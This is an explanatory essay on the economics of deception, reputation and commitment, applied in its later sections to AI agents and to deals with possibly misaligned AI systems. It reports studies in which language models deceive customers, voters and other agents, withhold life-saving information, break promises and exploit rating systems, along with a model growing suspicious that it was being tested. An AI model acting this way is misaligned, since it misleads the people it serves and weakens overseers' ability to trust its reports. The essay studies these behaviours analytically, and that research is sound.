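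Heidhues, Kőszegi and Murooka also found that a better product can help a worse one stay on the market. Suppose several companies sell both a good investment fund, priced just to cover its costs, and a bad one with hidden fees. Customers who learned about the fees would move to the good fund, which earns the companies no profit, so the companies have no reason to tell them. Customers who already understand the fees have chosen the good fund, so they don't complain about the bad one.

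George Akerlof and Robert Shiller made the most general claim of this kind in their book *Phishing for Phools* (2015). They argued that in a competitive market somebody will take any opportunity for unusual profit, including those created by people's ignorance and weaknesses. If one company refuses to exploit them, another will. The usual argument for markets relies on the same logic, that businesses will find every unmet demand. But the book supports the claim mainly with examples, and these can't establish how often deception wins. In the models above, that depends on quantities such as the share of naive customers and the value of the product.

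### Guarantees, inspectors and regulators

Akerlof's original article listed several ways markets and governments respond to this problem, including guarantees. A guarantee moves the risk of a bad car from the buyer to the seller, who knows how big the risk is. Guarantees work less well for credence goods. A garage that guarantees its repairs has a reason to do enough work, but the guarantee doesn't discourage unnecessary work, because a customer whose car runs well after a needless engine replacement has no reason to make a claim.

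Licensing can restore trade by excluding the worst sellers. Suppose that in Akerlof's example an inspector bans every car worth less than $1,000 to its owner. At a price of $2,000, all the remaining owners will sell, and the average car is worth $2,250 to buyers. The whole upper half of the market can then trade again, although buyers still can't tell one legal car from another.

Another remedy is an expert who buys cars, inspects them and resells them. Akerlof pointed out that a merchant who can identify and guarantee quality may earn as much as the difference between what a car is worth to buyers and what it is worth to its owner. For a car of quality 1, this is $500. Buyers have to trust the merchant, and a good reputation or a binding promise may make that possible.

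Having one person diagnose the problem and another sell the remedy can help buyers of credence goods. Dulleck and Kerschbamer give the example of doctors who prescribe drugs but leave pharmacies to sell them. A doctor who earns nothing from the drug has no financial reason to overprescribe it. But separating the roles loses the saving that Darby and Karni emphasised, which comes from having one person do both. That saving is small for a prescription but large when a surgeon has already opened the patient up.

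Regulators can also punish misleading advice, though sellers adapt to the rules. *Vague lies and lax standards of proof* (Drugov and Troya-Martinez, 2018) models a seller who chooses how biased and how vague to be, knowing that an authority may impose a fine. The advice becomes more biased and less precise if the authority demands stronger proof before it acts, or if more buyers are credulous. Rules about prices are easier to enforce than rules about advice. Requiring the hotels to advertise the full price of a room with parking would end their hidden charge, and no one would have to decide what a guest believed.

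### What kind of good is AI advice?

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) applies this branch of economics to AI agents that work on someone's behalf. An agent may have read documents that the person or program supervising it hasn't seen. Its reasons are hard to read from its internal parameters, and the explanation it gives may not match how it reached its answer. The paper compares this to the used-car market, in which the seller knows things that are costly for the buyer to find out. The comparison is strongest for agents with aims of their own, but the paper's evidence about such agents comes largely from simulated tests.

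AI advice ranges from easy to practically impossible to check, so it falls into more than one of the economists' categories. A recommended flight is close to a search good, because the traveller can look up other fares in a few minutes. A computer program is partly an experience good, because the user can see whether it runs or crashes, although a security flaw may stay hidden for years. Advice about whether to have an operation, settle a lawsuit or replace a boiler is much more like a credence good, because the person who follows it never learns what would have happened otherwise.

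The business model matters as well as the question. A shop's AI agent that works out what a customer needs and then sells it is in the mechanic's position. A general assistant sold for a flat subscription, with no commission on what it recommends, is closer to the doctor who doesn't own a pharmacy.

AI could also make other credence goods easier to check. Dulleck and Kerschbamer note that customers who can diagnose the problem themselves may have no credence problem, and a chatbot brings many people closer to that. In the garage example, customers tolerated a false-diagnosis rate of up to 27% because a second opinion cost $80. If an equally reliable opinion cost $3, they would start checking at 1%. But a chatbot can't take the engine apart and has only the customer's description of the noise.

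## Can reputation and binding promises make honesty pay?

Most of the sellers and advisers discussed so far have dealt with each customer only once. If a travel company hopes to sell the same traveller another ticket next month, it risks losing that sale by misleading them today. It can also commit to a rule in advance.

### What a liar stands to lose

Suppose a travel company earns a profit of π per period from a customer who trusts its chatbot. It could make a one-time extra profit of g by steering the customer to an overpriced ticket. The customer finds out with probability q and, if so, never comes back. A dollar next period is worth δ dollars now, where δ is a little below 1 because of interest and because the customer might stop flying for unrelated reasons.

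Losing the customer costs the company δπ next period, δ²π the period after, and so on, which adds up to δπ/(1 − δ). The company has no reason to cheat if

g ≤ qδπ/(1 − δ).

The table takes a one-time gain of 10 and a profit of 1 per period.

| Chance that the customer finds out | Lowest δ that keeps the company honest | Highest interest rate per period |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.909 | 10% |
| 50% | 0.952 | 5% |
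| 10% | 0.990 | 1% |
| 1% | 0.999 | 0.1% |

At an interest rate of 10% a year, δ is about 0.992 for a customer who buys a ticket every month, so the company stays honest even if the customer has only a 10% chance of finding out. For a customer who flies once a year, δ is 0.909, and the company has barely enough incentive to stay honest even if detection is certain. A roof surveyor whose clients never learn whether the advice was good has a q of about zero, so reputation can't keep the surveyor honest, however patient they are.

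A contract can add to the penalty for lying, but the penalty has to be large enough to make up for the lies that nobody discovers. If a company gains $10 from each lie and customers notice one lie in ten, a promise to refund the $10 costs the company only $1 per lie on average. If it had no repeat business to lose, it would have to promise $100 to cancel the gain.

### The profit that price competition removes

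The π in the formula is a profit above cost, which price competition is supposed to eliminate. Klein and Leffler worked out the consequences in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981).

Suppose good olive oil costs $8 a bottle to make and poor oil costs $5. Buyers can't tell which they have until they open the bottle at home. Each buys one bottle a year, the interest rate is 10%, and if a producer cheats one buyer, they all hear about it. If competition pushes the price of good oil down to $8, a producer makes no profit on good oil but can make $3 a bottle, once, by selling poor oil as good. Every producer would therefore cheat. Buyers can work this out, so they pay only $5 and expect poor oil, which means that nobody is deceived but good oil isn't sold.

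At a price of $8.30, an honest producer earns 30 cents a bottle every year. That income is worth $3 today, which is as much as cheating would bring in, so $8.30 is the lowest price at which honesty pays. If only one cheat in ten were detected, the lowest such price would be $11.

A rival couldn't win customers by cutting its price to $8.10, because buyers who know what oil costs to make would take that price as a sign that the rival was about to cheat. Klein and Leffler argue that producers instead compete by spending on things they can't resell, such as a logo, an expensive sign or a carpet cut to fit the shop. They keep spending until each has sunk about $3 for every bottle it sells in a year, at which point the 30 cents is just a normal return on the money. The investment works like a deposit, because a producer that cheated would lose it. On this view, even an advertisement with no information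 about the product shows buyers that the company has something to lose.

So competition and honesty are compatible here, but the argument asks a lot of buyers. They have to know roughly what good and poor oil cost to make, and refuse a bargain that looks too good. Buyers who simply pick the cheapest bottle would bring the $8 price back, and the cheating with it. Klein and Leffler also assume that a disgraced company can't start again under a new name, and that a cheat can't suddenly sell vastly more than before. (At an interest rate of 5%, the extra sales must be less than 20 times what an honest company would sell.)

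A known closing date would also ruin the arrangement. If everyone knows that a producer will shut down in ten years, it will cheat in the tenth, when it has no future sales to lose. Buyers therefore won't pay for good oil that year, so the producer has nothing to lose by cheating in the ninth, and so on back to the first. An uncertain closing date avoids this, though buyers then run some risk of dealing with a producer in its last year.

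### Why a good reputation wears out

In Klein and Leffler's model, buyers hear about every lapse. Real customers have weaker evidence, because an honest adviser sometimes gives bad advice and a dishonest one sometimes gives good advice by luck. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, proved that some reputations can't last under such conditions.

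One of their examples fits a seller who meets a new buyer in every period. The table gives the seller's payoff first.

| | Buyer trusts | Buyer is wary |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller is honest** | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Seller cheats** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single sale, the seller gets 1 more by cheating than by being honest, whatever the buyer does, so the buyer is wary and each gets 1. Suppose buyers think there is some chance that this seller is honest on principle, and they can see whether past sales turned out well but not what the seller did. A patient seller can then average almost 2 per period, measured from the start, by acting as a principled seller would.

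A seller with an excellent reputation risks very little by cheating occasionally. Suppose 10% of sales turn out badly if the seller is honest and 50% if the seller cheats, and buyers think the seller is either honest on principle or always cheats. After one bad sale, buyers who were 50% sure that the seller was honest are only 17% sure, while buyers who were 99% sure are still 95% sure. But bad sales accumulate, and buyers almost certainly learn in the long run that the seller isn't honest on principle. If buyers could see every act, a single lapse would expose the seller, and a reputation could last forever.

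A seller may stay somewhat honest after losing its reputation, because it still fears losing future business. With the percentages above, a patient seller can average at most 1.75 once buyers know the truth. The theorem also doesn't establish how long the decline takes, so a business might profit from its reputation for many years.

Cripps and colleagues suggest that lasting reputations depend on something that keeps customers unsure whom they are dealing with. If a restaurant might change hands at any time, customers can take a few bad meals as a sign of a new owner. A good owner therefore has to keep proving that nothing has changed, which is a reason to stay honest.

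### What a binding promise adds, and to whom

Commitment removes the temptation to deceive altogether, but the listener may still gain nothing. This happens in the best-known example of persuasion with commitment, from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011).

A prosecutor wants convictions, while a judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. The judge will convict if the chance of guilt is at least 50%. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, including which witnesses to call and which tests to run, but must by law report the result fully and honestly. The judge knows how the investigation works.

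If the prosecutor finds out nothing, the judge acquits everyone. If the investigation always finds the truth, the judge convicts the 30% who are guilty. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that, out of 100 defendants, implicates all 30 guilty ones and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Each implicated defendant then has exactly a 50% chance of being guilty, so the judge convicts all 60.

The prosecutor has told no lies, and the judge has drawn the correct conclusion from every report. Yet the judge gets 70 cases out of 100 right, the same number as if the judge had acquitted everyone without hearing evidence, so the whole benefit of the commitment goes to the prosecutor.

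How much a committed sender reveals depends on how the sender's payoff changes with the listener's belief. If the graph of this payoff curves upwards, the sender does best by revealing everything, because that pushes beliefs to the extremes. If it curves downwards, the sender does best by revealing nothing. The prosecutor's payoff jumps when the belief in guilt reaches 50%, so the best investigation brings as many defendants as possible to that threshold.

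Whether commitment makes a listener better informed also depends on what the sender can prove without it. Suppose the prosecutor knows the truth and has made no commitment. If he can claim anything without proof, he calls everyone guilty and the judge learns nothing, so commitment adds information. If he can hide evidence but not forge it, the judge can infer the truth from his silence, as with the sellers who withheld certificates. Commitment then reduces what the judge learns. In *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, Lizzeri, Frechette and Perego tested this reversal in the laboratory. People responded to commitment in the directions the theory predicts, though some senders didn't take advantage of it and revealed more than they needed to.

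The promise doesn't have to be fully credible. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* models an institution that sometimes issues the report it is supposed to and sometimes whatever its master wants. If the prosecutor could rewrite a fifth of all reports, he could still get 60 convictions by ordering a fairer investigation, one that implicated two in seven innocent defendants. The judge would allow for the tampering, and an implicated defendant would again have a 50% chance of being guilty. But if the prosecutor could rewrite more than three reports in seven, the judge would ignore them all and he would get no convictions. A commitment can therefore lose much of its credibility with no visible effect and then suddenly become useless.

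The listener must also be able to see what the sender has committed to. According to *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995), the advantage of moving first disappears if the other party sees the first move with even slight noise. A listener who is already sure what the sender chose will treat any contrary sign as an error, so the sender is free to choose something else. Users rarely know the rules AI providers set for conversations, so this condition is hard for providers to meet.

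Evidence can sometimes take the place of a promise. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) considers senders who don't want the listener to know everything, such as a worker whose employer would offer less if he knew how little she would accept. Under some technical conditions, a sender who can show hard evidence gains nothing from commitment. She might still be worse off than if she had no evidence, because the listener can draw conclusions from what she leaves out.

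### Why countries fight when a deal would suit both

Private information and weak commitment can lead to war as well as to bad purchases. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational leaders ever go to war when both sides could avoid the losses of fighting by agreeing in advance on the likely result.

Suppose two countries are dividing $100. Either can start a war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning all of the money. War is therefore worth $30 to each, and both would prefer any split that gives each more than $30. Fearon shows that such splits exist under broad conditions, so wanting the $100 isn't enough to explain a war. If the two sides fight, something must have prevented them from agreeing on such a split or keeping to it.

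One obstacle is that a country may have private information and a reason to misstate it. To extend the example with invented figures, suppose country A makes a single demand without knowing how much B would suffer in a war. There is a three-in-four chance that war would cost B $20 and a one-in-four chance that it would cost $5. A could demand $55 and be sure to get it. Or it could demand $70, which B would accept if war would cost it $20 but fight over if war would cost it $5. A would then get $60 on average, so it demands $70, and there is a one-in-four chance of a war that neither side wanted.

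If war would cost B only $5, B's leaders would like A to know it. But they would also claim a cost of $5 if war would cost them $20, because being believed would gain them $15. A therefore ignores what they say. Fearon proves that free announcements don't change the risk of war in a more general version of this game. The possibility of lying harms B's leaders when they are telling the truth, as it harmed the owner of the excellent used car.

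In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. He meant it, but the German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and Germany's leaders took little notice. Leaders can make a claim more believable by mobilising troops or staking their political careers on it. But such steps are convincing only if a bluffer would hesitate to take them, and the ones bluffers fear most tend to be those that might start a war.

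Fearon's other main obstacle is a commitment problem. Suppose the two countries agree on an even split today, but next year A's chance of winning will have risen to 90%. War will then be worth less than nothing to B, so A can demand the full $100. A might sincerely promise not to, but nobody can enforce the promise. B may therefore prefer to fight now for its $30, even if both countries are completely honest about their strength.

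### Promises that depend on the other side's promise

A one-sided promise would not have solved the problem of the two travel companies that each did better by misleading customers. If one had bound itself to honesty, the other could still have earned 4 by misleading customers, compared with 3 by being honest. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) makes the same point about games of this type, and describes an alternative from the economist Ehud Kalai and colleagues in which each party's commitment depends on the other's. Company A can promise to be honest if, and only if, B makes the same promise. B then earns 3 by joining and 2 by refusing, so it joins.

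DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) extend this to private information in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*. A party may be willing to reveal what it knows, but only to someone who has already agreed not to exploit the information. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that, under certain conditions and without a mediator, such promises can support an outcome that is efficient even when judged with everyone's private information known. Other equilibria may still be worse.

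One of Fearon's cases shows what a conditional commitment like this might do. Before the war of 1904, Russia's leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at even if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and an effective plan of attack, but proving its strength would probably have meant revealing the plan. With such a commitment, Japan could have shown Russia its files after Russia was already bound to accept the compromise they justified.

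Governments have no such device. It requires information that the holder can prove and a commitment that the other side can inspect and that can't be undone afterwards. Computer programs come closer, because two programs can in principle read each other's code before acting, and DiGiovanni and Clifton show how programs could carry out the scheme. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* objects that revealing source code may be impractical. Neural networks are also hard to inspect, because even someone who has all of a network's parameters can't easily tell what it will do.

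### Making honest offers to AI systems

Some AI safety researchers hope to make deals with future AI systems whose goals conflict with people's. A developer might, for example, offer a system money or computing power in return for evidence that it is misaligned, meaning that it wants something its developers don't. The system would have good reason to doubt the offer, because developers control its memory and everything it sees, and researchers routinely test models on invented situations.

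In Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, Lukas Finnveden proposes three policies to make such offers believable:

- **No deception about deals.** Developers would list the situations in which honest bargaining matters most and never fake them, while remaining free to deceive models in other tests.
- **An honesty string.** A company would choose a particular sequence of characters and never lie to a model in any conversation that contains it. The company would filter the sequence out of ordinary users' messages so that nobody else could misuse it.
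- **Compensation.** If a model harmed its own interests by helping people, perhaps because someone had deceived it, the company would later try to make up the loss. It would have to store the model and preferably its conversations until then.

Each of these proposals has a weakness. It is hard to say which fake situations are too similar to a real offer. The honesty string works only if a model knows about it and doesn't fall for a false one. No company could adequately compensate a system for giving up a good chance of taking over the world, and compensation would be worthless to a system that cares only about the coming year. Finnveden also accepts that developers sometimes need to test a model against every plausible lie, including lies about deals. He would warn such a model to expect these lies, even though developers would then be unable to bargain with it.

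Past experiments have set mixed precedents. In one experiment from the "sleeper agents" research, which studied models with hidden harmful behaviour, the researchers put a model in a situation much like a deal and did nothing for it when it confessed. Ryan Greenblatt later offered Anthropic's model Claude a deal to reveal its objections to its training, and kept the main promises. The prompt contained false statements about how Anthropic trains its models, but an Anthropic employee explained the true situation when Claude asked for more information.

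### Is a fake offer always cheaper?

There is an argument that policies like these can't work. For any honest offer, a company could make a false one that looks identical to the AI, with forged contracts and an invented history of kept promises. The AI would respond to both offers the same way, and the false one would save the company the payment. A rational company would therefore always make the false offer. An AI that understood this would believe no offers, so even the false ones would fail.

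This has the same structure as Fearon's announcements, and it also assumes that the parties meet only once. If later AI systems can find out what happened to earlier ones, the formula for the travel company applies. Here g is the payment the company saves by breaking its word, π is what it gains in each period from being believed, and q is the chance that later systems learn the truth. Public promises raise q because people would discuss them all over the internet. That discussion would end up in the training data of later models, where a company would find it hard to fake convincingly.

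The same formula shows where the reply is weak. An AI that thinks an offer has a 20% chance of being genuine will want at least five times what it gives up. But a larger payment is also more tempting to withhold, so raising the offer to make up for low trust can lower trust further. And if the stakes rise just before the relationship ends, a record of keeping small promises may count for little, as with the olive oil producer in its tenth year.

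Another reply is that convincing fakes may be hard to make. An AI can ask for evidence that its developers didn't prepare, and small slips can expose an invented scenario. In one test, an out-of-place "the" in the instructions was enough to make Claude Sonnet 4.5 suspicious. The AI can also set aside the possibility that people are deceiving it about everything, since in that case nothing it does will matter much. It can then ask how hard this particular offer would be to fake. But training a model on tens of thousands of made-up documents can implant plausible false beliefs fairly well, and larger models do not seem to resist this any better. Results with present methods therefore give some support to the claim that an AI couldn't tell a false offer from a real one.

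A company can rely less on an AI's trust by paying it immediately, in a form that the AI can check and nobody can take back. Computing time that the AI uses right away is safer than money in an account, because an AI can't legally own property or go to court if someone empties the account.

The AI has to be believable too. Developers can often check evidence of misalignment as soon as they receive it, but they might need years to find out whether an AI did its best on safety research, and they might learn that it had broken a promise not to seize power only when it was too late. The most practical bargain at present is therefore a small one, in which the AI hands over something people can check and is compensated immediately.

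## What do language models do when they compete?

So far the competitors have mostly been people, companies and the idealised players of economic models. Since 2025, researchers have also made language models compete as sellers, candidates, bidders and players of games, and counted how often they deceive. (The simulations by Collina and colleagues were different, because they computed equilibria from tables of utilities.)

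Competition could make a model deceptive during training, if the winning messages happen to be false and training reinforces them. A trained model could also deceive because the game it is playing rewards deception. In both cases, the economists' reasons for expecting honesty apply only if listeners can learn how often speakers lie, punish liars, or hear from a rival who knows the facts. In most of these experiments, listeners can do none of these things.

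### Training a model to win customers

In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), El and Zou trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. For the sales task, a model read a product description from Amazon and wrote competing pitches. GPT-4o-mini played 20 customers, who saw only the pitches and chose between them. The researchers then trained the model on the pitch most customers preferred. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments. El and Zou repeated this with campaign statements based on candidates' biographies and with social media posts based on news articles. GPT-4o then compared the messages with their sources and flagged false or harmful ones.

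The best-known result is that a 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, but these percentages measure different things and come from different versions of Llama. The 6.3% is the number of percentage points by which the trained model beat an even split, winning 56.3% of its contests with the untrained one. The share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%, a relative increase of 14.0%, or about three more pitches in every thousand.

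In the elections, the reported 4.9% gain in votes was Llama's, while the 22.3% increase in disinformation and 12.5% increase in populist rhetoric reported with it were Qwen's. On social media, a single version of Qwen gained 7.5% in engagement while producing 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour. The table shows each model's success alongside its own false statements, measured as misrepresentation in sales and disinformation elsewhere.

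| Task | Model, and what it learned from | Contests won against the untrained model | False messages before and after | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama, choices | 56.3% | 2.28% → 2.41% | +5.7% |
| Sales | Llama, choices and comments | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% | +14.0% |
| Sales | Qwen, choices | 50.1% | 0.91% → 1.43% | +57.1% |
| Elections | Llama, choices and comments | 54.9% | 5.08% → 6.41% | +26.2% |
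| Elections | Qwen, choices | 52.4% | 5.70% → 6.97% | +22.3% |
| Social media | Qwen, choices and comments | 57.5% | 1.66% → 4.79% | +188.6% |
| Social media | Llama, choices and comments | 52.4% | 7.78% → 5.53% | −28.9% |

Qwen's sales pitches don't fit the idea of a bargain in which a model gives up honesty for sales, because misrepresentation rose by more than half while sales hardly changed. Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate. False statements usually increased with training, but it is less clear that they increased sales. Training a model on pitches picked at random would show how much of the increase in false statements comes from selecting the winning pitches.

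El and Zou's examples raise the same doubt. One trained model advertised a watch case as soft, flexible silicone, though the product description didn't mention silicone. That claim could well attract buyers. Another wrote that a bombing had killed 80 people, when the article said at least 78. This change seems unlikely to win readers, so it looks more like a mistake than a lie. *Truthful AI* counts a falsehood as a lie only if it was selected because it benefits the speaker.

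The simulated customers never receive the watch case, so they can't discover the false claim, punish the seller or become more suspicious. They hear from two sellers, but neither seller can rebut the other. The experiment therefore shows how a model changes when its audience stays credulous, even if the model is told to be truthful. It doesn't test whether the deception would continue once customers discovered it. Human readers also preferred the trained models' messages in 520 of 925 choices, but they too had no chance to learn from experience.

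### Bidders that rewrite their own instructions

Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Deception*, changed the models' instructions instead of retraining them. Two agents bid for a contract, such as a technology project, and each knows only its own abilities, costs and timetable. GPT-4o plays the client and chooses a winner from what the bidders say. A second copy of GPT-4o, which can see the private information, counts the deceptive claims. After a session, an agent reviews what happened and rewrites its strategy. The researchers tested six models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, in 50 scenarios.

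When the instructions didn't mention deception, the agents won 2–10% of contracts before the revision and 20–48% after it. GPT-5's share rose from 6% to 48%. Ying and colleagues conclude that deception wins when agents evolve, but the agents deceived only slightly more after the revision. The share of sessions in which they deceived rose from 84–94% to 90–98%, and the average number of deceptive claims per session rose from 3.0–3.6 to 3.4–3.9. Such small increases can't easily account for several times as many wins. The agents may have learned to tell better lies, or simply to write better bids.

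Deceiving more often wasn't enough to win many contracts. When the researchers explicitly allowed deception in one-round bidding, GPT-5 used it in 78% of its turns, up from 64%, but won only 8% of contracts, up from 6%.

Ying and colleagues also asked some agents to look for honest strategies. Gemini then won every contract, but this tells us little about how a truthful bidder would do, because these agents still deceived. They did so in fewer of their turns, yet Gemini and Kimi K2 made more than five deceptive claims per session, compared with fewer than four after a revision without guidance. Ying and colleagues interpret the higher figure as a sign of greater rhetorical effort, although they define the measure as a count of deceptive claims.

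The paper calls deception "evolutionarily stable", a term from biology for a strategy that rare alternatives can't displace once it is common. Testing this would take many generations, but each agent revised its strategy only once. The client also never sees the finished work, so it can't find out which bidders exaggerated and avoid hiring them again. When bidders could question each other over several rounds, deception still appeared in at least 80% of sessions. This is less surprising given that a bidder who doesn't know a rival's real abilities can point out contradictions but can't supply the truth.

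### One agent knows which room is deadly

In *Four Bridges* (2026), by Casey, Simeone and colleagues, four agents in a Minecraft world must each choose one of four rooms. Three rooms contain food and the fourth is deadly, but only one agent knows which room is deadly. An agent scores 2 if it has a food room to itself, 1 if it shares with one other, 0 if it shares with more, and −1 if it enters the deadly room. The models were not trained for the game or told to deceive.

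If everyone survives, two agents have to share, so the best possible scores are 2, 2, 1 and 1. If one agent dies and the others spread out, the scores are 2, 2, 2 and −1. The group's total is one point lower, but the informed agent no longer risks sharing. It could also score 2 honestly, by warning the others and claiming a room early.

Across 392 games with eight models, the informed agent deceived the others 73% of the time. Casey and colleagues count an agent as deceptive if it neither shares its information nor uses it to help, so this figure includes withholding. The rate was 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 100% for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. More capable models in the same family were not less deceptive. Grok mostly stayed silent or went along with a plan that sent someone to the deadly room, while Claude Opus 5 itself proposed the deadly room to another agent in 90% of its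 games. The informed agent made an outright false statement about a room or its own knowledge in only one game.

Honesty had only a small effect on survival. At least one uninformed agent entered the deadly room in 81% of games in which the informed agent openly identified it, compared with 95% of other games. Many agents didn't believe the warning. Among agents that heard from an honest informant, 44% of those that expressed doubt went on to enter the deadly room, compared with 21% of the rest. The informed agent had a food room to itself in 91% of all games, and this varied little with how honest it was.

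The researchers then told all four agents that one of them knew which room was deadly, without saying which one. Deception fell sharply in six of the eight models, from 90% to 0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 100% to 18% for Claude Opus 5. Uninformed agents also heeded honest warnings, and only one of the 229 games with an honest informant had a victim. Economists would expect this drop in deception, because silence looks suspicious only when listeners know that somebody has the information. Casey and colleagues suspect that the other agents pressed the informed agent to identify itself. But some agents responded by lying outright. The number of games with false statements rose from one to 42, and Grok accounted for 28 of them. Most of the false statements were denials of knowing anything.

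Deception depended much more on what the listeners knew than on how badly they might suffer. Telling the informed agent that the deadly room was permanently fatal made a substantial difference only for Claude Opus 5, whose deception rate fell from 100% to 76%.

Honesty may have done an agent no harm in the first version only because the others ignored what it said. In a separate test, the researchers altered the internal activity of a smaller model, Qwen3.6-27B, to make it more honest. At the strongest setting, its deception rate fell from 86% to 0% and no other agent entered the deadly room. But Qwen had a food room to itself in only 27% of games, down from 80%. The other agents in this test believed warnings more readily and reacted faster than Qwen, so the drop might be larger or smaller against other opponents.

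Each game is separate, so listeners can't learn an agent's record or punish it later. There is also no second informed agent to contradict the first. The instructions told the informed agent that its knowledge was secret and told every agent to maximise its score, which may have made deception seem like part of the game.

### Do models lie when it is useful?

If models deceive for gain, they should deceive less when there is nothing to gain. *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Spontaneous Rational Deception?* (Taylor and Bergen, 2025) tested this with eight models that are now old. In the basic game, Matching Pennies, one player wins if both make the same choice and the other wins if the choices differ. The model secretly chose A or B and sent the other player a message before that player chose. Taylor and Bergen counted a game as deceptive when the model announced one choice but had made the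 other. The table gives the number of deceptive games out of 144 in each condition.

| Model | Basic game | All payoffs are zero | Message comes too late to matter | Reminder that lying is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 23 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 32 | 4 | 5 | 13 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 41 | 10 | 13 | 15 |
| Llama 3 70B | 71 | 32 | 25 | 58 |

All four models deceived much more often when deception could help them, although Llama also deceived in many games where it had nothing to gain. There is weaker evidence that models that reason better also lie more strategically. Across seven models, those with higher scores on a mathematics test showed a larger gap in deception between the basic game and a cooperative one (a correlation of 0.81). The correlations for the other two comparisons weren't statistically significant.

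The models also responded to details that should not matter to a player who is calculating payoffs. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, which has the same structure as the first table about the two travel companies, Claude 3 Opus deceived in 43 of 144 games when its options were called "A" and "B", and in 102 when they were called "cooperate" and "defect", although the payoffs were the same. The words may have led it to play this well-known game the way people in its training data do.

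Models can also break promises without any sign of a plan to deceive. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the rules of six simple games and told each model what it and the other players had publicly promised to do. Each model then chose its action in private. In one game, five diners split the bill equally. A diner who promised to order the cheap dish but orders the expensive one gets $5 more enjoyment and pays only $1.20 more, while the other four pay an extra $4.80 between them.

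The models broke 56.6% of their promises on average, ranging from 29% for Qwen3-30B to 68% for Gemini 3 Flash. When a model could gain from breaking a promise without harming the group, it broke the promise 73% of the time. When its gain would harm the group, as in the restaurant, it did so 38% of the time. Shi and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to assess the models' explanations for 20,428 broken promises. For most models, most of the explanations showed little or no recognition that the model was breaking a promise. Shi and colleagues conclude that the main problem is models pursuing payoffs without reflection rather than deliberate deceit.

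The design makes a lack of reflection likely, though. The researchers assigned the promises, so the models didn't make them, and asked for only a brief explanation. There were no other live players to deceive. The promises were also non-binding, so sensible players would give them little weight anyway. The bidding agents in *Evolving Deception*, whose task was to reflect on their strategy, seemed more deliberate. Gemini explicitly chose deception in 80% of its turns when it had no guidance. How deliberate a model's deception appears seems to depend partly on what the researchers ask it to write down.

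In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, the same team (Shi, Zhang and colleagues) had GPT-5.4 agents gather resources over many rounds while talking freely. When the agents had aligned goals, 28.7% of their messages were deceptive, compared with 21.7% for agents with competing goals and 19.3% for mixed groups. This is the result that fits least well with the idea that competition causes deception. Economic theory gives no reason to mislead someone who wants exactly what you want, so incentives can't easily explain why the aligned agents deceived most. Among those agents, impulsive deception was also about four times as common as planned deception.

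Competing agents showed the opposite pattern, with about four times as much planned as impulsive deception, but they also talked less and hoarded resources. Across the groups, between 61% and 93% of the rounds with planned deception contained no deceptive message, because the agents planned to withhold something. Competition may therefore have made the agents more calculating while lowering the share of their messages that were false, which researchers would miss if they counted only lies.

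### Audiences that learn

Taylor and Bergen also gave the listener more chance to adapt by having models play Matching Pennies three times, with both players seeing the choices after each game. Between the first game and the third, deception fell from 24 of 144 games to one for Claude 3 Opus, and from 72 to 30 for Llama 3 70B. If the models had been protecting their reputations, deception should have been most common in the last game. The researchers counted only messages that announced a choice, so the models may have stopped making announcements rather than started making true ones.

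In the game *Among Us*, a crew tries to identify the impostors among them, so listeners are suspicious from the start. Milkowski (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, studied 1,100 games between AI agents and found that they deceived mostly through evasive answers rather than outright lies. Agents deceived more under social pressure, but this rarely improved their chances of winning. Deceivers thus seem to gain less when listeners are wary, but the game assigns some players the job of deceiving, so it can't show whether they would otherwise have chosen to do so.

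In *CONSCIENTIA* (2026), researchers train two groups of agents over repeated rounds in a simplified New York City. One group tries to cross the city efficiently, while the other earns advertising revenue by talking these travellers into routes lined with billboards. No agent knows which group the others belong to. The travellers learned to trust somewhat selectively but remained highly vulnerable to persuasion, so giving listeners a chance to adapt doesn't guarantee that they will learn to resist it.

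*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), by Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, reports the experiment closest to a real market. GPT-4o plays both the sellers and the buyers, and all of them remember earlier rounds. Each seller chooses its product's true quality and the quality it advertises, and the price depends on the advertised quality. Buyers discover the true quality after paying. They can then leave a good or bad rating, which becomes public after a delay, and they can choose another seller.

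Lei and colleagues found that ratings alone didn't keep the sellers honest, and that sellers exploited weaknesses in the rating system without being told to. Deception fell when sellers could back a claim with a deposit, which a buyer could win by paying a small fee to prove the claim false. To use invented figures, suppose a product advertised as high quality sells for $10, and a good one costs $6 to make and a bad one $2. Lying earns $8 and honesty $4. If a false claim also forfeits a $7 deposit, lying earns only $1. Sellers can still lie without offering a deposit, so buyers have to treat a missing deposit as a warning, as they did with missing certificates.

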